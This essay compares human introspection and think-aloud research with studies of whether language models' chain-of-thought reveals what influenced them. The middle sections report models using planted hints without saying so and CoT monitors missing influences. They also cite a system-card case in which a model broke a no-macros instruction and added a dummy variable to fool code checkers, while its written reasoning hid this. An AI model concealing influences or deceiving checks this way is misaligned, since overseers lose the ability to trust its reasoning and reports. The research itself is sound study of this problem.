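Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, then answers them again with hints pointing to options it did not choose the first time. If 30 answers change to the hinted option and 12 of their explanations mention the hint, the disclosure rate is 12/30, or 40%. But a model's answers also vary by chance. If five of the 30 would have changed the same way without a hint, and none of those five explanations mentions one, the disclosure rate for the answers that the hint influenced is 12/25, or 48%.

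People remember a question they have just answered, so experimenters usually compare groups instead of asking the same person twice. This comparison can show that an influence affected some people, but not which ones.

### Reasons for choosing stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known study of this kind, in which interviewers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

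In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Learning the pairs doubled the average frequency of target answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, saying instead that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. Some of them were probably right, since about half of those who gave the target answer after learning the pairs would have given it anyway.

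People also named influences that had no detectable effect. Researchers had students read part of a novel in which a baby drowns, and removed a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read the description thought it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by applying shared beliefs about what usually causes what, without consulting any memory of how they decided. They might say they preferred a pair of stockings for its finer knit because that is a plausible reason, unlike the pair's place on the table. If so, outsiders should guess the same reasons. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having people read a long job application in which five facts varied, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's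 desk. The participants rated the applicant and estimated how each fact had affected their ratings. Observers who had not read the application guessed how such facts would affect their own judgments. The table shows the correlations.

| Rating | Participants' reports with the actual effects | Participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
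| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The participants knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' guesses about those ratings were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

Agreement between participants and observers doesn't prove that they used the same method. On intelligence, participants could have answered correctly from memory while observers guessed right. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared method, because an accurate memory would have prevented them. But each correlation covers only five facts, so it has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Of the three ratings that participants misjudged, only liking meets that threshold, with a correlation of 0.89.

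Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other limits. They had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The questions also came after the choice, so the studies don't show what people could notice if someone interrupted them while they were choosing.

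*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested whether people know the causes of their decision, whereas introspection concerns the process of deciding. A shopper could correctly remember comparing the fabrics and finding the right-hand pair the softest without knowing that its position made it seem softer. This is a good objection to the claim that people know nothing about how they decide, but the shopper's account still wouldn't explain why the right-hand pair sells best.

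### Explaining a choice they did not make

The stocking study compared choices across a group, so any particular shopper might still have given the right reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect wrong explanations from individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

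People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) when they happened, and no more than 26% even counting those they reported noticing afterwards. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that later interviews confirmed people had missed the swap and were not just afraid to mention it. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect, which they call choice blindness, in people tasting jam and smelling tea. Participants noticed no more than a third of those swaps, even though some flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

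Some people justified their supposed choice with features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Those features can't have been their original reasons. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile when the photograph in their hand showed a solemn woman, so they evidently remembered something of the real choice.

People explained swapped and unswapped choices with equal emotion, detail and confidence. Johansson and colleagues suggest that people may invent most of their ordinary explanations too. The similarity is weak evidence for this, because people can sound equally confident whether they remember their reasons correctly or invent them.

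*People confabulate with high confidence* suggests that people invent reasons mainly when they had little internal basis for the decision. Someone who barely prefers one face to another has little to remember about why they chose it. This explanation is compatible with the original experiment's finding that people were no better at noticing swaps between faces that looked very different, because such faces can still be almost equally attractive.

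### Reporting what mattered in a choice

More recent evidence suggests that people can know a good deal about their decisions. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. Each home had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the standard account of such choices, people pick the home with the higher value of

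w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉,

where each a is an attribute and each w is the weight the person gives it. People can also take shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute. Morris and colleagues worked out each person's weights and shortcuts from their choices, then compared them with what the person reported. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone uses the full formula. Only 40% of people did here, so the earlier studies probably underestimated how accurate people are.

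The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights that best fitted their choices was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 in a study of films. On average, 147 decision scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 for homes. The reports also met Nisbett and Wilson's stricter standard, which requires people to be more accurate about their own choices than observers are. Observers saw all of someone's choices and earned money for guessing the weights accurately, but their correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People were less accurate in reporting which shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% got the whole combination right, compared with 17% expected by chance.

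This is compatible with the stocking study. The participants choosing homes knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they made their decisions, and they could see the nine attributes. A person can know how much they cared about traffic without knowing that they favoured whichever home was on the right of the screen.

Inner speech might account for some of the accuracy. Someone who silently decides to "just take the quietest street" can follow that rule and later remember the sentence. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is an easy rule to put into words. But the correlations remained high (0.75 and 0.82) when these people were excluded, so simple rules can't fully explain the accuracy.

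### Hints that models use without mentioning them

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues (2023) with introducing the planted-cue design to research on chain of thought. In one of their experiments, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. This made models more likely to choose A on the next question, but their written reasoning gave other grounds for the answer and, as with the stockings, left out the effect of position.

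*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. One kind of hint was a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. For this more worrying kind, Anthropic reports rates of 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

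The traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Disclosure was also less common on harder questions, with a relative drop of 44% for Claude and 32% for R1.

### Disclosure rates in 2026

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used for each token poorly predicted its disclosure rate.

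DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of the hints it used, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made models more likely to mention them. The measured rate also depends on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper by Young, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for telltale phrases gave 74.4%, the same search with language models judging the unclear cases gave 82.6%, and a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7%. Sonnet judged every case by a stricter test, which required the reasoning to depend on the hint. A trace that mentions a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and then argues for the same answer on other grounds can pass the phrase search but fail the stricter test.

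Newer models don't necessarily disclose more. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a report from Redwood Research, tested 30 models. Every Claude model tested, including Fable 5, still used such hints, although Anthropic had written that some of its newer models hardly did. OpenAI's GPT-5 disclosed the hints it used fairly often, whereas the GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, which covers 11 models, GPT-5.5 concealed the most. The figures for OpenAI's models are less certain because Redwood could see only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit hints that the full text mentions.

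Models also work with emails, notes and files, where an influence may be less obvious than a hint in the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, before asking for advice on matters like a vote on resettling refugees. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. Some versions stated it outright, while in others the model had to infer it from raw material such as emails.

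Gema and colleagues looked for more than a mention. They counted a trace as open only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those whose trace records the decision, then the share that follow it silently is

F × (1 − V).

For example, if F = 0.5 and V = 0.4, 30% of all answers follow the preference without a record of the decision. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool or when they had to infer it. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 across models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

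Each issue had only two sides, so some answers whose traces didn't mention the preference probably matched it by chance rather than because it influenced them. The comparison still suggests that tests with hints in the question overestimate how much of an influence a reader would find in the trace of a model working through someone's inbox.

### When the hint gets into the text

The conditions under which models mention hints are more informative than any single rate. Redwood found that all 30 models disclosed incorrect hints more often than correct ones, typically by 34 percentage points. Part of this gap was an artefact, because correct hints appeared only on questions that the model had first got wrong, and models sometimes solve such questions on a second attempt without help. After Redwood removed the questions where this happened, the typical gap was still 19 points. Young cites a similar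 result from Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

A likely reason is that a model can support a correct answer with ordinary arguments. If the hint is wrong, those arguments support a different answer, so the model has to mention the hint to justify the answer it gives.

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* found that models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. When a hint required computation before it revealed the answer, they did this only about as often as one would expect by chance. A model can copy the letter C in a single forward pass, but it may need to write down the steps if decoding a clue takes several. This fits chain of thought's role as a workspace. It also helps explain why disclosure can fall on harder questions, as Chen and colleagues found, since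 a harder question doesn't make the hint any harder to copy.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Besides leaving out outside influences such as hints, models can give a wrong account of their own method. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59 when it answers immediately. They built an approximate copy of the network from units that each respond to a recognisable pattern, then traced which units contributed to the answer.

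The network used two methods in parallel:

- One set of units estimated the size of the sum. They responded to a number near 36 plus a number near 60, which gave a total of about 92.
- Another set worked out the last digit. They responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which gives a total ending in 5.

Later units combined the two results to get 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. The network did this without carrying a 1 from the ones to the tens.

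When asked how it had got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The arithmetic is correct, but the method doesn't match what the tracing found. The copy only approximates the model and may have missed some of the computation, but it would have to have missed a great deal for the schoolbook account to be accurate.

The mismatch is less strange given how the model learned each skill. It learned to add because training rewarded correct predictions, whatever method the network used. It learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying. Nothing in that training required the explanation to match the method. Similarly, in Nisbett and Wilson's account, people asked for their reasons give their culture's standard explanation.

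The finding concerns an explanation the model wrote after answering immediately. If the model wrote the same steps before answering, it could use them to work out the answer.

### Turning internal activity into text

Tracing a computation unit by unit is slow, and developers now also use tools that describe a network's internal states in ordinary language. Anthropic's version, called an activation verbalizer, gives researchers a description to compare with the model's written reasoning.

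akulakov, in *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, recounts an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The model wrote a script that used macros, apparently against its instructions, and added a variable named "No_macro_used=True" that did nothing. The verbalizer's description of its internal state included a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". The written reasoning contained nothing of the kind. In its system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic also reports signs of reasoning about being graded that did not always appear in the text.

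A verbalizer's output can be wrong too, because it is generated text that may sound plausible even when it is inaccurate. It might also describe information that the network contains but doesn't use. Researchers can check a verbalizer by planting hints. They have some reason to trust it if it describes hints that changed the answer but were missing from the trace, and describes no hint when none was planted. They can then suppress the internal state it described and see whether the answer changes back.

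### How far the comparison holds

An explanation can leave out an influence and still include reasoning that affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that any short account of a large parallel computation has to leave things out, so a trace that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* adds that sentences in a trace usually contribute to the reasoning, and mentioning the hint may not. The hint can still nudge the reasoning toward option C, for example by making the arguments for C seem a little stronger. To test this, researchers can delete the hint from the prompt but keep the trace. If the model still answers C, the trace was enough to produce the answer.

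An incomplete reasoning trace may be as bad as a false one for someone relying on it to catch bad influences. For example, if a bank wants to know whether an applicant's surname affected a loan decision, a trace with sound reasoning about income doesn't help if it leaves out the surname.

Another difference is that Nisbett and Wilson questioned people after they had chosen, whereas a reasoning model writes its trace before it answers. The trace is more like thinking aloud, in which people speak while they work. The model's answer to the user is the part of its output that most resembles the shoppers' explanations. Young searched for words connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select an answer, not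 to list what had influenced them, so an answer that omits the hint isn't necessarily hiding it.

The biggest problem with comparing people's explanations to models' is that models learned to explain themselves from human writing. When a model makes the same mistake as people, it may have learned the explanation from that writing without anything like the human process behind it. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Google's Gemini's account of writing a poem about elephants included the claim that it had read the poem aloud several times. Comșa and Shanahan argue that such a report counts as introspection only if the internal state it describes helped cause it. They accept one modest example, in which Gemini used its consistent, unsurprising recent text to estimate correctly that it had a low temperature, the setting that controls how random its word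 choices are.

That estimate meets their definition but not Nisbett and Wilson's standard, because anyone who read the same text could have made it. Morris and colleagues give an equivalent human example, in which you infer that a song is playing in your head because you notice you have been humming it.

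## Checking, backtracking and subgoals in transcripts of problem-solving

People who explain a decision afterwards may have to guess how they made it. Psychologists can reduce the guesswork by asking people to think aloud while they work on a problem. The psychologists then divide the transcript into steps and label each one, a method called protocol analysis. A model's chain of thought is already a transcript, so researchers now label its steps in much the same way.

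### Coding a transcript

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made the method famous with *Human Problem Solving* (1972). In one of their puzzles, each letter stands for a different digit, and D is 5:

```
  D O N A L D
+ G E R A L D
-------------
  R O B E R T
```

Newell and Simon split each solver's transcript into short phrases and worked out what the person had tried or discovered at each point. They wanted to write a computer program that would go through the same steps. The invented transcript below uses simpler labels of the kind researchers now apply to language models.

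| What the solver says | Code |
|---|---|
| "Two 5s are 10, so T is 0, carry 1." | Forward step |
| "Next I want to find R." | Subgoal setting |
| "It's odd, and it's bigger than D. Say it's 9." | Forward step |
| "For O plus E to end in O, E has to be 0 or 9." | Backward chaining |
| "T is 0, so E is 9." | Forward step |
| "But I've already made R 9." | Verification |
| "So R isn't 9. Go back and try 7." | Backtracking |

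The solver is now on the right track, since the solution is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970.

Coders need rules for telling similar steps apart. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) instructs a language model to code a step as verification if it checks a result that the trace has already computed. A change of course after a failed check counts as backtracking, but moving on to the next calculation does not. A step that only repeats an earlier result is coded as "other".

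Coding think-aloud recordings by hand is slow. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, recorded people playing the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Two of the researchers took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 recordings, so the full set of 4,947 would have taken one person about 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them all in under two hours for $74, although it agreed with the two researchers less than they agreed with each other.

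### What people can report while they think

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, distinguished between voicing a thought and explaining it. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 might have in mind the carried 3, then the first partial product, 315, and can say these aloud with little extra effort. If they have a picture in mind, they must first find words for it, which may slow them down but shouldn't change what they do next. To explain why they started with the 7, however, they have to think about something they would otherwise have ignored, and this could change how they continue.

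The theory also predicts that people can describe less of a task the more they practise it. An adult adding 3 and 4, for example, retrieves the 7 directly from long-term memory, so there are no intermediate steps to report.

Ericsson and Simon used the same reasoning to answer Nisbett and Wilson, whose shoppers gave wrong reasons for choosing stockings. They argued that people give inaccurate reports when asked about things they never attended to, because they have to infer an answer. A person asked "Did you use X as a subgoal?" can also say yes without remembering anything. An unprompted remark such as "I was first trying to get X" is much better evidence that the person used the subgoal.

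In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined the results of 94 studies to test whether thinking aloud changes performance. According to *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, they found no effect when people only voiced their current thoughts, but people did better when they also had to give explanations. Some tasks and groups may be exceptions. In *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, Fox and Charness (2010) found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on a test of completing visual patterns.

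More recent studies have mostly found that thinking aloud has little effect. In *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023), it did not disrupt people's performance on verbal questions with tempting wrong answers. The recordings also showed that researchers' usual assumption, that correct answers to such questions required reflection and the tempting ones did not, misclassified 19 to 31% of responses.

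Wurgaft and colleagues compared 640 people asked to think aloud with 60 who were not. On the same problems, the think-aloud group solved 49% and the other group 53%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.067). The think-aloud group also took about seven seconds longer per problem (p = 0.008), but both groups found the same problems hard. So thinking aloud probably slows people down a little without changing how they reason. The transcripts are incomplete, though. Even with automatic reminders to keep talking, 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings contained nothing relevant to the problem.

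The transcripts can still suggest why people fail. Participants solved only 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the others, and 47% of those who failed a division problem never mentioned dividing. Only 9% of the recordings contained a subgoal set by working backwards from 24, such as "Can I make 12?" People solved 65% of problems when they set one subgoal, 53% when they set none and 47% when they set several. Setting one subgoal may help, and people who set several may have done so because the first ones failed. But these differences shrank or disappeared when Wurgaft and colleagues used either of two less accurate models to code the transcripts, so they need confirming.

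### Why one small model improved and another did not

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining in two small language models. The models played Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. For example, one way to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

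Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B both started out poor at the game. Gandhi and colleagues gave them identical reinforcement learning, with four attempts at each problem. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen began to write longer traces and solve more problems. It finished at about 60% correct, and Llama at 30%.

The coded traces suggested a reason, since even before this training Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama did. Its improvement also coincided with more verification and backtracking. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally, so a model that never backtracks can't learn from rewards that backtracking helps.

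To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama by training it on a small set of example solutions that contained chosen behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning. When the examples included backtracking, Llama did as well as Qwen or better. It stayed at roughly 30 to 35% when the examples had an empty trace or placeholder text as long as the real examples, so learning to write more does not by itself explain the improvement.

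Surprisingly, examples that reached wrong answers worked as well as examples that reached right ones, provided they contained the same behaviours. This makes sense if priming gives the model the habit of trying another route when one fails, and reinforcement learning can then correct mistakes learned from the examples by rewarding attempts that reach the target.

These experiments are better evidence than a correlation between checking and success, because the researchers changed the behaviours and observed the results. But the examples taught more than phrases, since even the wrong solutions showed how to search for an answer by trying a combination, comparing it with the target and trying another. The experiments therefore support teaching this kind of search, but they do not show whether the phrases that coders look for are necessary.

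Which behaviours are useful may also depend on the game. When the examples contained all four, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. In Countdown, combinations are easy to try and check, so a model may do well without much planning. People playing the Game of 24 rarely worked backwards either.

### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's report on R1-Zero made this behaviour famous. While solving an equation, the model wrote "wait" several times, mentioned an "aha moment" and began to re-examine its steps. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that a model could learn to rethink its approach through reinforcement learning alone, without examples of how to do it.

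Qwen already checked and backtracked before reinforcement learning, which casts doubt on the idea that such behaviour has to emerge during it. Gandhi and colleagues also cite a 2025 post by Zichen Liu and colleagues, *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, which reported that several models wrote reflective passages before any reinforcement learning, and that these passages often did not lead to a correct answer. A model trained on many people's accounts of solving problems can write "aha" without having had a sudden insight. Reinforcement learning may still have made reflection more frequent and more useful.

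A better sign of rethinking is a change in the answer the model would give if stopped partway. Scalena and colleagues cut traces short and found that, in a good proportion of its traces on mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b first became confident in one answer and later settled on another. Those traces averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. When the model solved the same problem several times, it also tended to pass through the same provisional answers. Written reasoning can therefore include real changes of direction, although rechecking rarely changes an answer the model has already settled on.

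### People and models on the same problems

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) coded transcripts from people and models with the same 28-element scheme. They collected 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud about 30 problems, and one trace per problem from each of 15 open-weight models. GPT-4.1 scored each element in each transcript as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2). The table gives average scores, adjusted for transcript length because longer transcripts contain more of every element.

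| Element | People, right answer | People, wrong answer | Models, right answer | Models, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Backward chaining | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Setting and adjusting goals | 0.97 | 0.69 | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |

Verification correlates with success in both people and models, and more strongly in models. Backtracking is harder to interpret. It correlates with success in these model traces but hardly at all in people. In a much larger set of model traces that Li and colleagues also coded, backtracking correlated with failure on problems with a standard procedure. We would expect these mixed results if solvers sometimes backtrack because they have caught a mistake and sometimes because they are lost.

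When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning often became incoherent, and they sometimes said they were bad at this kind of problem. The models' reasoning stayed almost as coherent when they failed, so readers have less warning that an answer is wrong. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found something similar when models were asked to continue the spoken thoughts of students using a tutoring program. Its subtitle describes the results as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident".

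Judging from the averages that Li and colleagues report, about 80% of the model traces reached a right answer, compared with only about 38% of the human ones. Many of the people who failed probably never found a way to approach the problem, so some of the difference in coherence may be due to how stuck they were. People were also speaking rather than writing and could leave well-practised steps unsaid, which may help explain why 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces.

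Some of the clearest differences between people and models appeared when Li and colleagues compared ten story problems, which had definite solutions, with ten open-ended cases. On the open-ended cases, people talked slightly more about their goals and the limits of their knowledge, while models wrote less about both. Models also checked their work much less on these cases, whereas people checked about as much on both kinds of problem. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to check from training on questions with verifiable answers, and so check less when there is nothing to recalculate. This fits what Gandhi and colleagues found in Countdown, where every attempt can be compared with a target, but Li and colleagues did not test it by changing the training.

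People and models can use the same elements very differently. In one of the other ten problems, which called for a diagnosis and a solution, the task was to decide what to do about a close friend who takes a day or two to answer messages. One participant and the model Olmo-3-7B both concluded that the two friends had different styles of communicating. The participant talked about feeling hurt and wanting reassurance, in 285 words, while the model took 744 words to analyse the situation of "the user" from outside.

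### Whether a check took place

When a transcript contains "Wait, let me check", a coder can see whether a calculation follows, but not whether the calculation could have changed the answer. A coder can also miss checks that aren't put into words. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it dropped the remarks and tried one combination after another until it found a solution. Someone counting verbal checks would conclude that Qwen had become less careful, although it must still have been comparing its results with the target in some way.

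Researchers can learn more from experiments that change how much a model checks. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) found that irrelevant text in the prompt shortens models' reasoning. When they put a long passage of Shakespeare before olympiad mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B's average trace fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Traces were usually shorter too when the model had already answered an unrelated question in the conversation or had to solve two problems at once.

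Accuracy fell by different amounts when traces got shorter. The largest reduction in length was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash on graduate-level science questions that each followed an unrelated question, and its accuracy hardly changed (89.6% to 88.7%). When text by Shakespeare preceded the same science questions, gpt-oss-120b's traces shrank by about two-thirds and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Some of the missing text was evidently unnecessary. Some of it probably did help the models answer correctly, although the irrelevant text could also have harmed accuracy in other ways.

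Much of the missing text was checking. In Qwen3-32B's traces, the Shakespeare passage shortened the part before the first proposed answer by 12% and the part after it by 36%. To rule out the possibility that these particular traces gave the model less reason to check, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. With no irrelevant text, the model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases and wrote "wait" in 11%. With 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text, it ended its reasoning in 46% and wrote "wait" in 5%. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the irrelevant text must have caused the difference.

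They then tested whether more checking would help by adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of traces that two models had written after the Shakespeare passage. The models continued from there, with the passage either kept in the prompt or removed.

| Condition | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare in the prompt, no added check | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Check added, Shakespeare kept | 68.3% | 68.5% |
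| Check added, Shakespeare removed | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Problem alone from the start | 72.7% | 74.5% |

When the passage was still there, Gemma solved about five more of the 400 problems with the added check and Qwen about three more, differences that could easily be due to chance. When the passage was removed, adding the check helped Gemma solve about 19 more. The same sentence after the same reasoning can therefore lead to a more or less effective check. Even Gemma's larger gain doesn't show that the word "check" mattered, because Rodionov and colleagues did not try a neutral sentence that would also have kept the model writing.

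Training a model to write as much as usual doesn't fully solve the problem either. Rodionov and colleagues trained a version of Olmo-3-7B on examples that included irrelevant text. When they put a long, unrelated conversation before each mathematics problem, the model's traces shortened only slightly, from 2,869 tokens to 2,606, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.8%.

Planting an error in a trace would test more directly whether a model checks its work. For example, a trace for 47 + 38 could drop the carried 1 and arrive at 75. Researchers could then add "let me check" to some copies of the trace and a neutral phrase, such as "let me write this up", to others. If the model corrects the answer to 85 more often after "let me check", those words help to start a check. If it corrects the answer equally often after both phrases, it checks without needing the words. If it keeps answering 75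 after announcing a check, the announcement is empty. Experimenters could run the same test on people by secretly altering an interim total on a screen. Someone who says "let me check that" and then confirms the altered total has probably not redone the sum.

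## Learning by explaining to oneself

Checking a step can help someone solve their current problem, and talking through material may also change how well they solve new ones later. Psychologists have studied this in students who explain a textbook to themselves, and AI researchers have trained models on explanations the models wrote themselves.

### Students who explain more

In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues had eight students learn mechanics from a university textbook and think aloud while studying three worked examples. Such examples list the steps but often leave out the reasons. In one, a block hangs from three knotted strings, and the text says to treat the knot as "the body" without explaining why. The reason is that the three forces meet at the knot and must cancel out because it isn't moving. The students then solved 19 problems, and Chi and colleagues compared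 the four who did best with the four who did worst.

| Average | Four best | Four worst |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the problems | 82% | 46% |
| Minutes spent on each example | 13 | 7.4 |
| Explanations of the physics per example | 15.9 | 4.3 |
| Remarks about not understanding, per example | 9.3 | 1.1 |

Both groups said about as much while solving problems, so the best students weren't simply more talkative. Both also started with a similar grasp of Newton's laws, able to state 5.5 of the laws' 12 components on average before the examples. While explaining the examples, the best students mentioned three more components, and the others almost none. The best students also noticed more often that they were confused. Three of the four questioned the instruction about the knot, and none of the other group did.

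The study had eight students and grouped them by their results, so it can't show that explaining caused the success. A student who cares more about physics might explain more, study for longer and solve more problems.

In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) gave 24 eighth-graders a 101-sentence passage about blood circulation. They prompted fourteen of the students to explain each sentence after reading it and had the other ten read the passage twice. Scores rose by 32 percentage points in the prompted group and 22 in the other. On the harder questions, which required students to work out things the passage didn't state, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. One prompted student, for example, read that the septum divides the heart and inferred that it keeps the blood on the two sides from mixing. That inference helps answer a question about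 why a hole in the septum is harmful.

The comparison had two flaws. Reading twice was supposed to take as long as explaining, but the prompted students studied for an average of 2 hours 5 minutes and the others for 1 hour 6 minutes. The experimenter also asked the prompted students what 22 parts of the system were for. The passage gave the purpose of only half of those parts, and many of the harder questions depended on the other half, so the experimenter may have helped the prompted students by telling them what to think about.

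### How large and lasting the benefit is

Kiran Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 64 studies, with 5,917 learners in total, that tested prompts to self-explain. According to Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a review from the Technical University of Munich, prompts raised performance by 0.55 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65). Just over 70% of the prompted learners did better than the average learner without prompts. Prompts still helped, but less, when the learners without prompts received a ready-made explanation.

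The effect of self-explanation varied with the prompt and the material. Clearing House Unterricht's *Individual findings of the meta-analysis at a glance* (2023) gives an effect of 0.87 for prompts to explain a concept and 0.19 for prompts to explain one's own planning or performance, though only three studies tested the second kind. The effect was 0.79 for studying text and 0.36 for worked examples, the material with which Chi and colleagues first noticed the effect.

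Explaining may help students learn because they produce the explanation or simply because they end up with one. The *Hausmann Study*, on the research site LearnLab, separates these possibilities by giving some students the explanations. In its preliminary results, these students learned as little as students who paraphrased the material, which suggests that producing the explanation matters.

*Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate gains from self-explanation on tests given right after the session, but much more limited evidence of gains in classrooms or after a delay.

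### New knowledge without new data

In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo treats self-explanation as one form of "learning by thinking", along with mental simulation, analogy and reasoning. All of them raise the puzzle of where new knowledge comes from when nothing new comes in from outside.

Lombrozo's answer is that a mind can contain information in a form it can't yet use. Someone may know that today is Wednesday, and that they shouldn't use a certain car park on Wednesdays, but drive there anyway. Putting the two facts together gives them no new information about the world, but it lets them act on what they already know. Similarly, rewriting a Roman numeral in ordinary digits makes it easier to see whether the number is even. The students reading about blood did receive new information, but both groups read the same passage,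 so any extra gain from explaining must have come from what they did with it.

Psychologists have proposed several ways explaining could do this. One is by filling gaps. In the blood study, 41% of the explanations connected a sentence with earlier ones, and 30% connected it with everyday or background knowledge. But if explaining worked only by filling gaps, a ready-made explanation should work about as well, unless students ignore it.

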